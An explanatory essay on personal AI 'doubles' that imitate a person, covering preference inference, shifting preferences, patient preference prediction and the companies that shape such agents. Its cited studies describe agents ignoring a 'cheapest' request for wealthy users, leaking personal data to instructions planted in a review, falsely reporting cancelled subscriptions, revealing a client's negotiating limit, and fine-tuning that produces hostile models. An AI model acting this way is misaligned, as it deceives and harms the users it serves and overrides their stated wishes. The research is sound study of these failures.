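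People don't know they have some of these habits. Kleinberg and his co-authors describe an audit of Facebook which found that the news feed ranked posts from white users' Black friends lower than posts from their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. People told the researchers they valued both about equally. The auditors found no such pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. A double that sorted someone's messages by which ones they usually open first could neglect some of their friends in the same way.

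A double that corrects for all this by overriding Keane's late-night order has started to decide which of her wishes count. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a system's goal is to satisfy the preferences it has inferred, and the person pursues them imperfectly, the system does better by taking the decision away from the person. Few people would want a double like that in charge of anything more than small purchases.

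### Models that agree until something changes

A maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R never behave differently, so the choice between them can seem purely philosophical. Builders are more likely to meet explanations that fit everything a person has done so far but lead to different predictions about what she will do next. Keane's refusals, for example, fit both a dislike of moving and care for her father.

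Economists often infer preferences because past behaviour alone may not show how people would act under new conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer what people want from sequences of their choices. One of its examples is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation. A model that only summarises how Danes have behaved under the tax gives no basis for predicting what they would do under a much lower one. Economists therefore estimated what car buyers wanted and used that to calculate how they would respond. Rawat and Rust stress, however, that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. An estimate could fit the high-tax years perfectly and still give a bad forecast, and data from those years would not reveal the error.

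A similar problem could arise with Keane's flights. She has flown a dozen times and always bought the cheapest ticket, because she is saving for her father's care. One model of her has learned that she wants to spend as little as possible. Another has learned that she buys what people on her salary usually buy, which so far has also been the cheapest ticket. Both models make the same predictions for all 12 flights. When she gets a promotion, the second model starts booking her into business class.

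### Dearer recommendations for wealthier users

Something like this happens when researchers give current AI systems information about a user's wealth. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials in which 13 language models from the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families acted as personal shopping assistants. Nobody told the models to imitate the user, so they were not strictly doubles, but they had the kind of access a double would have and chose on the user's behalf.

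The researchers made 32 synthetic users, all called Alex, by combining two versions of each of five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The assistants recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans in Colorado, or doctoral programmes in computer science. Each assistant had to search the same list of 200 options and return five recommendations, and the researchers compared their average prices. In some trials the model could look up Alex's profile, in others it could read some or all of ten emails, and in a control condition it had no information about Alex.

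Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for every kind of purchase where they gave enough valid answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 could look up the user's profile, it recommended flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy users than to low-income ones, and insurance that cost $284 more a month. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. The flight gap was only $13 for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT model, and $107 for GPT-5.

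Most of the difference came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Compared with the control condition, information about the user raised the average recommended fare by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for low-income users. For insurance, the corresponding changes were an increase of $172 and a decrease of $14.

Hiding some of the information had mixed effects. Without the financial part of the profile, the flight gaps shrank to between −$11 and $17. When Priyanshu and colleagues hid employment, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more on the remaining financial information. The models could also infer wealth from emails about topics such as tax returns. The gap disappeared when they saw only the subject lines, which were identical for rich and poor users. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could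 open only two emails and $59 when it could read all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and when limited to two emails, it nearly always opened the two financial ones.

The most troubling results come from trials where Alex asked for the cheapest flight. For this same request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users. The $208 gap is the difference between the two groups, although the paper's discussion at one point describes it as the excess over the cheapest option. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had much smaller gaps of $21 and $20. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything against price. Setting a numerical limit, such as a fare under $200, brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

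### Accurate and disloyal at once

Wealthy people probably buy more expensive flights on average, so a model that recommends them may predict quite well. Suppose that six out of ten wealthy travellers who ask for the cheapest flight buy a more expensive one. A double that always chose the more expensive flight would match six purchases in ten, while one that always chose the cheapest would match four. The first double would score higher on decision fidelity despite ignoring every request.

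A double that can't tell which travellers meant "cheapest" literally should follow the instruction, because four of them did mean it. It could be argued that the other six got what they really wanted. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models may read "cheapest" as the cheapest flight that this person would be comfortable with. A human secretary might do the same for an employer who hates long layovers, but a good secretary would have learned about the layovers from the employer, not from a tax return, and would mention the $91 ticket.

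Alex wasn't a real person, so the experiment can't show whether the more expensive recommendations were accurate predictions. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't show that these recommendations were bad for the user when the request gave no preference about price. They used only two levels of wealth, which probably makes the signal clearer than it would be in a real inbox. Each trial was a single request, with no long-term memory and no instruction to ignore the user's finances.

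More importantly for doubles, the profiles described Alex's circumstances but not how Alex shops. When the models inferred that a wealthy Alex would pay more, they had to rely on what they had learned about wealthy people in general. A double with Keane's 12 cheap flights in its memory might have done much better, or it might have disregarded them because of her promotion. The trials therefore show that current models will weigh a guess about a type of person against what the person has asked for, but not how often a double with good records would do so.

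### Making assumptions about human error

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few modest assumptions about how people plan would let an observer infer the rest from data. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but not always. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an action *a* is proportional to e<sup>βR(*a*)</sup>, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. If Keane chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, then β times the difference in reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The assumption rules out the idea that she prefers coffee and always fails to get it. It doesn't show how much she prefers tea, since a strong preference with a low β would produce the same 73% as a weak preference with a high β.

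Assuming that a person's choices are noisily rational can let an observer infer much more about her values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that she does about as well in the long run as the best policy would, it can in general infer only which action she prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the others. For noisily rational choices, the paper proves limits on the error in the inferred rewards. It also warns that people don't fit this assumption very well, because a perfectly noisily rational chooser would have to know the exact value of every option.

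The assumption also fails for crisps. If Keane eats them nine evenings out of ten, noisy rationality implies that she strongly wants to. An observer needs a model of her particular mistake. One common model of impatience cuts the value of everything that isn't immediate by some fraction, say a half. If the crisps give her 5 units of pleasure now and 8 units of regret tomorrow, in the evening she compares 5 with half of 8, so she eats them. On Saturday the pleasure and the regret are both in the future, so she compares half of 5 with half of 8 and leaves the large bag on the shelf. The same two numbers explain both choices, and they imply that she would be better off without the crisps, provided that the impatience is the mistake.

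An observer who knows someone's bias can learn more about their aims than if that person were rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person who stands near a dangerous hole and could go for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer learns nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows what she wants. But this works only if the observer already knows she is over-optimistic.

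It can be impossible to tell from a person's choices alone whether her memory is accurate or biased. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees which options a person picks but not how they turn out. Suppose Keane's local café is good on half of her visits, and she remembers 40% of the bad visits as good ones. She will act as though it were good 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). Someone with an accurate memory and a café that really is good 70% of the time would behave the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for biases of this fixed kind, an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which explanation is right.

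They have more success with confirmation bias, where people discount bad news more heavily the surer they already are. An observer can expose it by forcing a run of failures, because a biased person keeps choosing the option after an unbiased one would have given up. To do this, a personal double would have to deliberately book Keane a series of bad lunches. It would be easier to let the double see how her choices turn out. The theorem rules this out, but a real double with access to her messages could often do it.

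### Asking the person

The simplest way to find out what Keane wants is to ask her. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared asking people with learning from their choices. In their study, 267 American participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent (Claude Opus 4.5) received a participant's 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. The participants then answered 13 new questions themselves, and their earnings could depend on the agents' choices as well as their own.

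The agent given the choices matched 74% of the new answers, compared with 71% for the agent with written instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about the participant. An agent given only two past choices from the harder questions did as well as the one with instructions. The weakness seems to have been in how the instructions were written, because the match rate rose to 73% when a model wrote them from the participant's choices. Leaving out ties, 56% of people correctly picked which agent would be more accurate, which is not reliably better than chance.

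This result modestly favours behaviour over words, but it doesn't settle the argument about values, because Ellis and Huang scored both agents by how well they predicted later choices. If a participant had written "stop me taking silly risks" and then taken one, an agent that followed the instruction would have scored worse. Lotteries on a screen are also less tempting than a bag of crisps. Ellis and Huang leave for future work the cases where people are impatient or want to look good, which are the cases where a person's statement would be most useful to a double.

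When agents had both the choices and the instructions, and the two pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Whether Keane's double follows what she wrote or repeats what she did may therefore depend on which company's model it runs on, and she is unlikely to know that when she chooses a model.

Better questions might help people say what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model guides users through a conversation about their values to help them work out how an AI agent should act. Keane might never think to write that strangers in the house terrify her father, but she would probably say so if her double asked why she hadn't hired a carer. The approach is based on the idea that people form many preferences while reflecting on them, so the questions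 may change a person's preferences as well as reveal them.

### Keeping to familiar choices

Some doubles may not need values. If Keane's double only renews her train pass, orders milk and tells clients when she is free, her past behaviour covers nearly every decision it will face. It could hand everything else back to her. Rawat and Rust similarly argue that economic models can predict the effects of some policies without inferring anyone's preferences, if those policies have varied enough in the past.

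This is a good answer to the worry about new situations, as long as the double can recognise one. Keane's thirteenth flight looks like the other 12, and only the promotion makes it different. The answer is much weaker for the inversion problem. Eating crisps is one of the most familiar things Keane does, and a double could predict it almost perfectly from her record. For choices like that, she would do better to give the double a rule, such as two small bags a week. Most of the capable models in Priyanshu and colleagues' trials treated rich and poor users nearly alike when the request included a number.

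## The view that a person has no fixed set of choices to copy

A friend asks Keane whether she would put her father in a care home for a fortnight so that she could take a holiday. She says yes on Monday, but when another friend asks on Thursday, she says no. Her father's condition hasn't changed, and she means both answers. A double that says yes would match only one of them, and ten more years of her email might not show which answer was really hers.

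People who hold this view think that "what Keane would choose" is often an incomplete description, like "the temperature in Cork". It refers to a definite choice only once somebody specifies the day, the wording of the question and how long she has to think. This is a problem both for copying her choices and for inferring her values, since both need a definite target. If her choice changes with these details, whoever builds the double has to pick one version, and her records may not show which to pick.

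### The same question on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

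Three of the repeated pairs were easy. Nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and individuals stuck to their usual choice more than 99% of the time on average. The other three pairs divided people. In one, the first patient would gain ten years of life and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years but was obese and had no dependants. On these harder pairs, people departed from their usual choice between 12% and 14% of the time. Two answers from the same person would conflict more often than that. If someone departs from her usual choice at random 14% of the time, her answers on any two occasions will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

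Carelessness doesn't explain this very well. The software asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In the example above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the rest. Participants wavered most when their other answers suggested that the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards.

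Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person from different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 73% for models of two different people. When the researchers ran the same procedure on answers generated by a perfectly consistent rule, the models agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency between a person's sessions could come from fitting models to so few answers.

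A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates. Its 404 participants, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. One such model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted most than for the 147 steadiest people. In three of four tests, its predictions for the less steady group also got worse as more time passed after training.

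Both studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so they may not show how often people waver over decisions that have real consequences for them. Some of the wavering may also come from indifference. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one today and the other tomorrow without changing her mind, and a double that chose between them at random would copy her quite well.

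### Answers that people make up when asked

Many psychologists think that people often have no ready preference and construct one while deciding, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. If that is right, Keane had no preference about care homes until someone asked her, and she formed one on Monday and another on Thursday. Her two answers would then not be noisy readings of a single hidden preference.

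This makes it hard to decide which answers to copy. In the groups that made up about half of Keswani and colleagues' sample, people's choices depended on fewer patient characteristics as the sessions went on. If people were getting tired and taking shortcuts, a double should copy their early answers, but if they were working out what mattered to them, it should copy the later ones. Keswani and colleagues say that a record of choices can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't include people's reasons for changing.

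Asking people for their reasons might help a double learn their values, but it can also change their answers. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study by much the same team, four participants changed their minds about whether a characteristic mattered while reasoning about it. Two of them changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count after the interviewer asked them to explain their view.

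A double could handle this by reporting probabilities, such as a 60% chance that Keane would agree to the care home. That would be honest and useful to a researcher, but it doesn't help when the home needs a yes or no by Friday.

### The person recorded, the person now and the person hoped for

Someone who gives conflicting answers within a few days may be undecided, but over 20 years a person can go from being quite sure of one thing to being quite sure of the opposite. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if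 he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self and not as him. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

Parfit thought the wife might feel that she had obligations to two different people, and that only the young man, who is no longer there, could release her from her promise. If a double made the decision instead, one trained on the young man's letters would hand over the land, while one that went on learning from his current correspondence would keep it. Each is an accurate copy of him at some date, so better prediction would not settle what to do.

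One reason to follow the present person's choice is that he has to live with the result, and people are normally free to change their minds about their own affairs. But people sometimes foresee a lapse and guard against it while they are thinking clearly, as Keane does when she buys only small bags of crisps, and this favors the recorded person. The young Russian's case is also more persuasive because most readers like his plan. If he had instead been a miser who made his wife promise never to let him give anything to the poor, few people would want her to hold him to it when he became more generous at 50. This suggests that much of the promise's force comes from the peasants' need for the land, not from any special authority of earlier selves.

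A double could also copy the person someone hopes to become. Keane has told friends for years that she wants to stop answering clients at weekends, but she still does it every weekend. A double that followed her hopes would leave Saturday's messages until Monday. She might be grateful, but nobody could check its choices against her past behaviour, because she has never done this. It seems safer for a double to act as she does now unless she asks it to follow her hopes. Even then, it has to tell whether she really asked for the change or someone else planted a false claim in its memory.

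### When the double changes the person

So far Keane has changed for her own reasons, but she might also change because of what her double writes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested a simpler version of this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, whose suggestions favoured one side. Those with the assistant tended to argue its side, and in a survey afterwards reported opinions closer to it.

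Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found similar shifts among 2,582 people who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them didn't remove the effect. In both experiments, the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided and measured opinions right after the writing, so neither shows that a double would permanently change its person's mind. A double's bias would probably be weaker, but it would affect every draft for years.

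A double can also seem to become more accurate by changing what its person chooses. Suppose Keane, writing for herself, agrees to 40% of requests for weekend site visits. Her double drafts an acceptance every time, and she lets the draft stand in half the cases where she would otherwise have refused. She now agrees to 70% of requests (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). The double's match with her final decisions has risen from 40% to 70%, although it has learned nothing about her. If the builder then retrains it on her sent mail, the new records will reinforce its tendency to accept.

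Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's preferences can change over time, and an AI system's actions can influence those changes. They showed that training a system as though preferences were fixed can reward it for changing them in ways the person may not want. They also compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for, and found that each either permitted some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

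A double trained only to imitate past records has no incentive to make its person easier to please, because nothing it does can change those records. It gains that incentive once a company scores it by how often the person accepts its drafts, because a person who is easier to please accepts more of them.

### Patients who can't be asked

The question of what someone would choose is most pressing in hospitals. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with a 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

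In many countries, the person who decides for such a patient, called a surrogate, should choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this rule into a question of fact (what would the patient have decided, if able?) and a moral claim (that doing the same is right). Surrogates often get the question of fact wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered separately about hypothetical illnesses. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer about 68% of the time, and were no more accurate when the patient had picked them or the two had discussed the patient's wishes. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, surrogates in these studies were right 79%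 of the time on questions about the patient's current health but only 58% of the time on questions about dementia.

Even these figures can flatter surrogates. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, surrogates and patients agreed 96% of the time on whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of patients wanted it, and 97.5% of surrogates said they would. Two groups answering yes that often, with no knowledge of each other, would agree 95.1% of the time by chance. A statistic called kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

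κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The surrogates evidently knew that people want treatment for strokes, but not much about the particular patient.

Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on a patient's emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. Doctors and relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how sure she would be. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2026 reply to their critics, that they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. They cite a prototype by Starke and colleagues that uses somewhat different methods and predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy.

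That is about as good as a typical relative, but it doesn't show that the prototype copied anyone in particular. Shalowitz and colleagues applied one rule to all patients, predicting that they would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. On a set of fairly easy questions, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

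In all these studies, a prediction counts as right if it matches what the patient said about a hypothetical illness. If people form some preferences only when asked, they might have answered differently a week later, or once they had the illness. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can know for sure what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Patients who recover can give their view, but the illness may have changed it.

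In their reply, they also give up the aim of predicting the patient's actual choice. They think the system should recommend an intravenous drug that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have refused it because of a morbid fear of needles. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide which of her reasons were deep and which were only fears, as with Keane's Saturday and late-night orders of crisps.

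### A correct forecast is not consent

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that something would still be missing even if the forecasts were always right. Medical ethics ranks the grounds for deciding on a patient's behalf, with her earlier instructions first, then her presumed wishes, and then her best interests. A prediction, however good, belongs with the presumed wishes.

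One reason for this ranking is that instructions are usually better evidence. The other is that a patient who signs an advance directive is making a decision as well as giving information about herself. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Similarly, a pollster who knows exactly how Keane will vote still can't cast her vote for her.

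Earp and colleagues agree that explicit instructions should come first. Their system is for patients who left none. The usual alternative for those patients is a relative's guess, which isn't the patient's consent either. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, makes the same point. If autonomy means making one's own decisions, neither a surrogate nor a program can provide it. Better predictions would help on the other common idea of autonomy, that treatment should fit what the patient cares about.

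The patient could also consent earlier, by authorising the system while she is well and saying which of her records it may use. Or the system could draft an advance directive for her to read, correct and sign, which would make the forecast her own decision. Earp and colleagues credit this suggestion to two of their commentators. Funer and Hempeler would rather use digital tools to help people write such directives in the first place. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write them, and cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences end-of-life decisions.

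This is a good defence of prediction for a woman in a vegetative state, but a poor one for most uses of a personal double, because someone like Keane can be asked. If her double accepts the Rotterdam job without asking, it replaces her consent with a prediction, when she could have given or refused that consent in a minute. She could fairly complain that nobody had asked her, even if she would have said yes.

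John Danaher and Sven Nyholm offer a more general test in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024). They think it is permissible to create and use a duplicate of someone if

- the person gives informed consent to its creation and its continuing use,
- it does at least some good,
- the people who deal with it know what it is,
- its makers take appropriate steps to limit harm, and
- the situation doesn't call for the real person to be there.

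Accuracy isn't a separate condition, though a very inaccurate double would probably fail the condition on harm. Keane's double could meet all five conditions when it tells clients which days she is free. It would fail the last if it sat with her father in her place, however well it spoke. Requiring continuing consent also answers Parfit's case, at least for doubles, because the middle-aged Russian could switch off a double that his younger self had set up, whatever he had once made it promise.

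### Choices that don't change

The most serious difficulty for this sceptical view is that many choices hardly vary. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, people chose the patient with the clearly stronger claim to a kidney more than 99% of the time, even on different days and with the details shuffled. A double that gave the kidney to the other patient would be wrong. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that asking once may be enough where there is good reason to expect a clear preference. A builder can often find out which preferences are clear by asking Keane the same questions a few weeks apart, and can have the double consult her about the rest.

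These were also the pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, so a general language model could probably get them right with no information about the individual. A personal copy would then be needed mainly for contested choices. People may waver more on those, but the same experiment shows that some have settled preferences. On each of the three pairs that divided the participants, between 15 and 23 people gave the same answer every time. If a double got one of those answers wrong, the person's inconsistency could not explain the error. Scores that divide a double's accuracy by the average person's consistency can hide errors of this kind.

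Keane may have no settled view about two weeks in a care home, but she does have one about the Rotterdam job. Plenty of engineers would take it, but she has turned down two like it for a reason that still holds. If her double accepts, its builder can't plausibly claim that she might have said yes on another day.

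## The view that a double serves whoever supplies and hosts it

If Keane's present employer hosts her double, and the double refuses the Rotterdam job as she would, the refusal suits both her and her employer, so it doesn't show whose interests the double serves. A better test would be an offer she would gladly accept from another firm in Cork. Her employer could add a line to the double's instructions telling it to turn recruiters away, and she might never learn that the other firm had written.

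People who hold this view think the accuracy of a double matters less than who can change it. They describe a double as what lawyers and economists call an agent, someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Lawyers ask what the agent owes the principal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes five duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. An agent must be loyal, stay within its authority, keep the principal's confidences, be candid and be diligent. Economists ask why an agent would do all this when its interests may differ from the principal's and the principal can't watch everything it does. For example, an estate agent on commission may prefer a quick sale to a high price.

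The companies around a double earn money, although the double itself does not. A supplier trains the base model, and a host runs the double and writes its standing instructions. When the double shops or books, a website chooses which options it sees. The supplier, the host and the website can each change what the double does, even when Keane hasn't changed.

This view applies even if the double is accurate. An accurate double would be especially useful to someone bargaining against Keane, because they could ask it for the lowest salary she would accept.

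### What a supplier can change

Suppliers can alter a model's general character by accident, through training that seems unrelated to character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would secretly give a user bad code, as well as how to write it.

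Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for such changes inside the model in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had a model answer the same questions under instructions that encouraged a trait, such as flattery, and under instructions that discouraged it. They then subtracted one average from the other:

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

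The result is a direction in the model's activations that strengthens the trait when added while the model runs. Models that fine-tuning had moved further along this direction tended to show the trait more afterwards. Training on wrong answers to maths problems was sometimes enough to move a model in this way.

A supplier could use this method to catch an unwanted change before releasing a model, but Keane couldn't, because the method requires the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only as an online service generally don't share. She might notice that her double's drafts had become more agreeable, but she couldn't tell whether the supplier's training or her own recent emails had caused the change. However, neither study involved doubles, and neither shows a supplier deliberately training models to favour itself.

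Replacing the base model is a bigger change. Records in a prompt or memory store can move to the new model, but a fine-tuned add-on works only with the weights it was trained with, so the builder must train another. Even with identical records, the new double may choose differently. In Ellis and Huang's lottery study, Claude and GPT-5.4 chose differently from each other when people's instructions conflicted with their past choices. The replacement would affect every double built on the old model at the same time.

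### A weaker model that people didn't notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when people's agents run on different models. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend and instructions drawn from the interview. The agents traded without consulting anyone. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

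Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The company kept this secret from them. Across all four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. The same buyer bought one broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

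People rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had used both and ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. The sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus, but the results suggest that many people wouldn't notice a weaker agent. The seller of the bike, for example, had no reason to think that another model would have got $65.

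Instructions mattered less. People who told their agents to bargain hard didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher initial asking prices. Yet the agents could follow instructions about manner very closely. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept up the act while it haggled. If this holds more widely, Keane could make her double sound like her with a good prompt, but how well it bargained would depend mostly on the supplier's model.

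In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices brought in books to trade and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading. The choice of model again affected the results of negotiation more than the instructions did. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agents put 61% of pairs in the same order as their person, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market's failures came mostly from what the agents didn't know about people, not from poor trading. In *Project Deal*, for example, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The snowboard matched his taste, but he probably wouldn't have bought it himself.

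Both experiments used volunteers from the company that makes the models, who traded small items with colleagues. Anthropic says it didn't make the first market especially competitive, and a car dealer's agent would probably be less friendly.

### What a website can change

When Keane's double books a hotel, the booking site controls the order and labels of the hotels and the questions on the form. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested how much this matters with 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The users and websites were computer programs. The models had much of what a double would have, including standing instructions, dated notes on the user's preferences and 12 personal details such as a passport number and a health condition, but they weren't imitating anyone.

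Each user wanted the cheapest option that met their requirements. The agent was to share only what the service needed, and to ask before sharing two details that the user had named. It succeeded only if it made the right purchase, kept to these rules and its spending limits, and reported truthfully what it had bought. Liu ran 151 situations in a plain version and again with one thing changed at a time, so that the effect of each change could be measured separately. The main results, averaged over the models, were:

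| Change from the plain version | Effect on success rate | Effect on the agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The form has two "recommended" fields that the service doesn't need | −14 points | They sent an unneeded detail in 58% of tasks, up from 2.4% |
| A customer review contains instructions for AI assistants | −8 points | When the review requested personal details, they sent at least one in 41% of tasks, up from 0.7% |
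| The user's notes say to ask about a preference | −4 points | They asked in only 46% of tasks |
| A dearer option has a countdown and a scarcity warning | −1 point | They booked it in 14% of tasks, up from 11% |
| A dearer option moves to the top as a sponsored "best match" | 0 | They booked it in 12% of tasks, up from 11% |
| An optional extra is already ticked | 0 | They bought it for 11% of users who didn't want it, up from none, but left it out less often for those who did |

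Requests for data therefore did far more harm than the ranking of options. Keane might not discover the leak for a long time, because her booking confirmation would show the right hotel at the right price, but not that the hotel now had her income or her passport number.

The small effect of ranking may not carry over to doubles. Liu suggests the effect could be small because each user gave a clear rule, and an agent told to find the cheapest suitable option can ignore a "best match" label. A double that had to work out from old emails which hotel Keane would like wouldn't have such a simple rule, so the label might sway it more. Another benchmark, CAVEAT, found that agents bought the best product much less often when sellers used sponsored placement and similar tactics.

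The most common breach happened without any pressure from the website. In 22% of plain tasks, the agents submitted a detail that the user had asked them to check first. The service needed the detail in nearly all of these cases, so the user would probably have agreed, but the agent still made a decision that the user had expressly reserved. The models also often booked the wrong thing in the plain version, with the share of correct choices ranging from 13% to 93%. These failures count somewhat against the view that disloyalty comes from the companies around a double, because a badly made agent can disobey its user without benefiting anyone.

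Overall success ranged from 2% to 82%. The tasks were possible, since a simple program that followed fixed rules succeeded every time without asking any unnecessary questions.

Liu also had the agents cancel subscriptions on websites that tried to keep the customer with a discount or a pause. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, the agents never accepted one across 1,343 attempts. When the user only asked them to cancel, agents accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three of the models accounted for nearly all of these. In 184 of the 440 obstructed attempts that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled.

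### What the other side of a negotiation can change

A person bargaining with Keane's double can choose what to say to it, but can't retrain it or edit its instructions. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu put the same 17 models into negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each agent knew some private facts, the worst terms its user would accept, and which offers needed approval. Its opponent was a program that made concessions by fixed rules and used one of seven tactics, such as false urgency or a very low opening offer.

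A negotiation counted as a success only if the model reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of negotiations, compared with 92% for a careful agent that followed fixed rules. Many failures would have looked like successes to the user. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach.

Most of the models were better at respecting the user's limit than at keeping it secret. In one exchange, a broadband company offered a credit of $140. The agent replied that its client would settle for $165 but would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The company settled at $145. The client would see a deal within her limit and would have to read the messages to learn that her agent had probably cost her up to $20.

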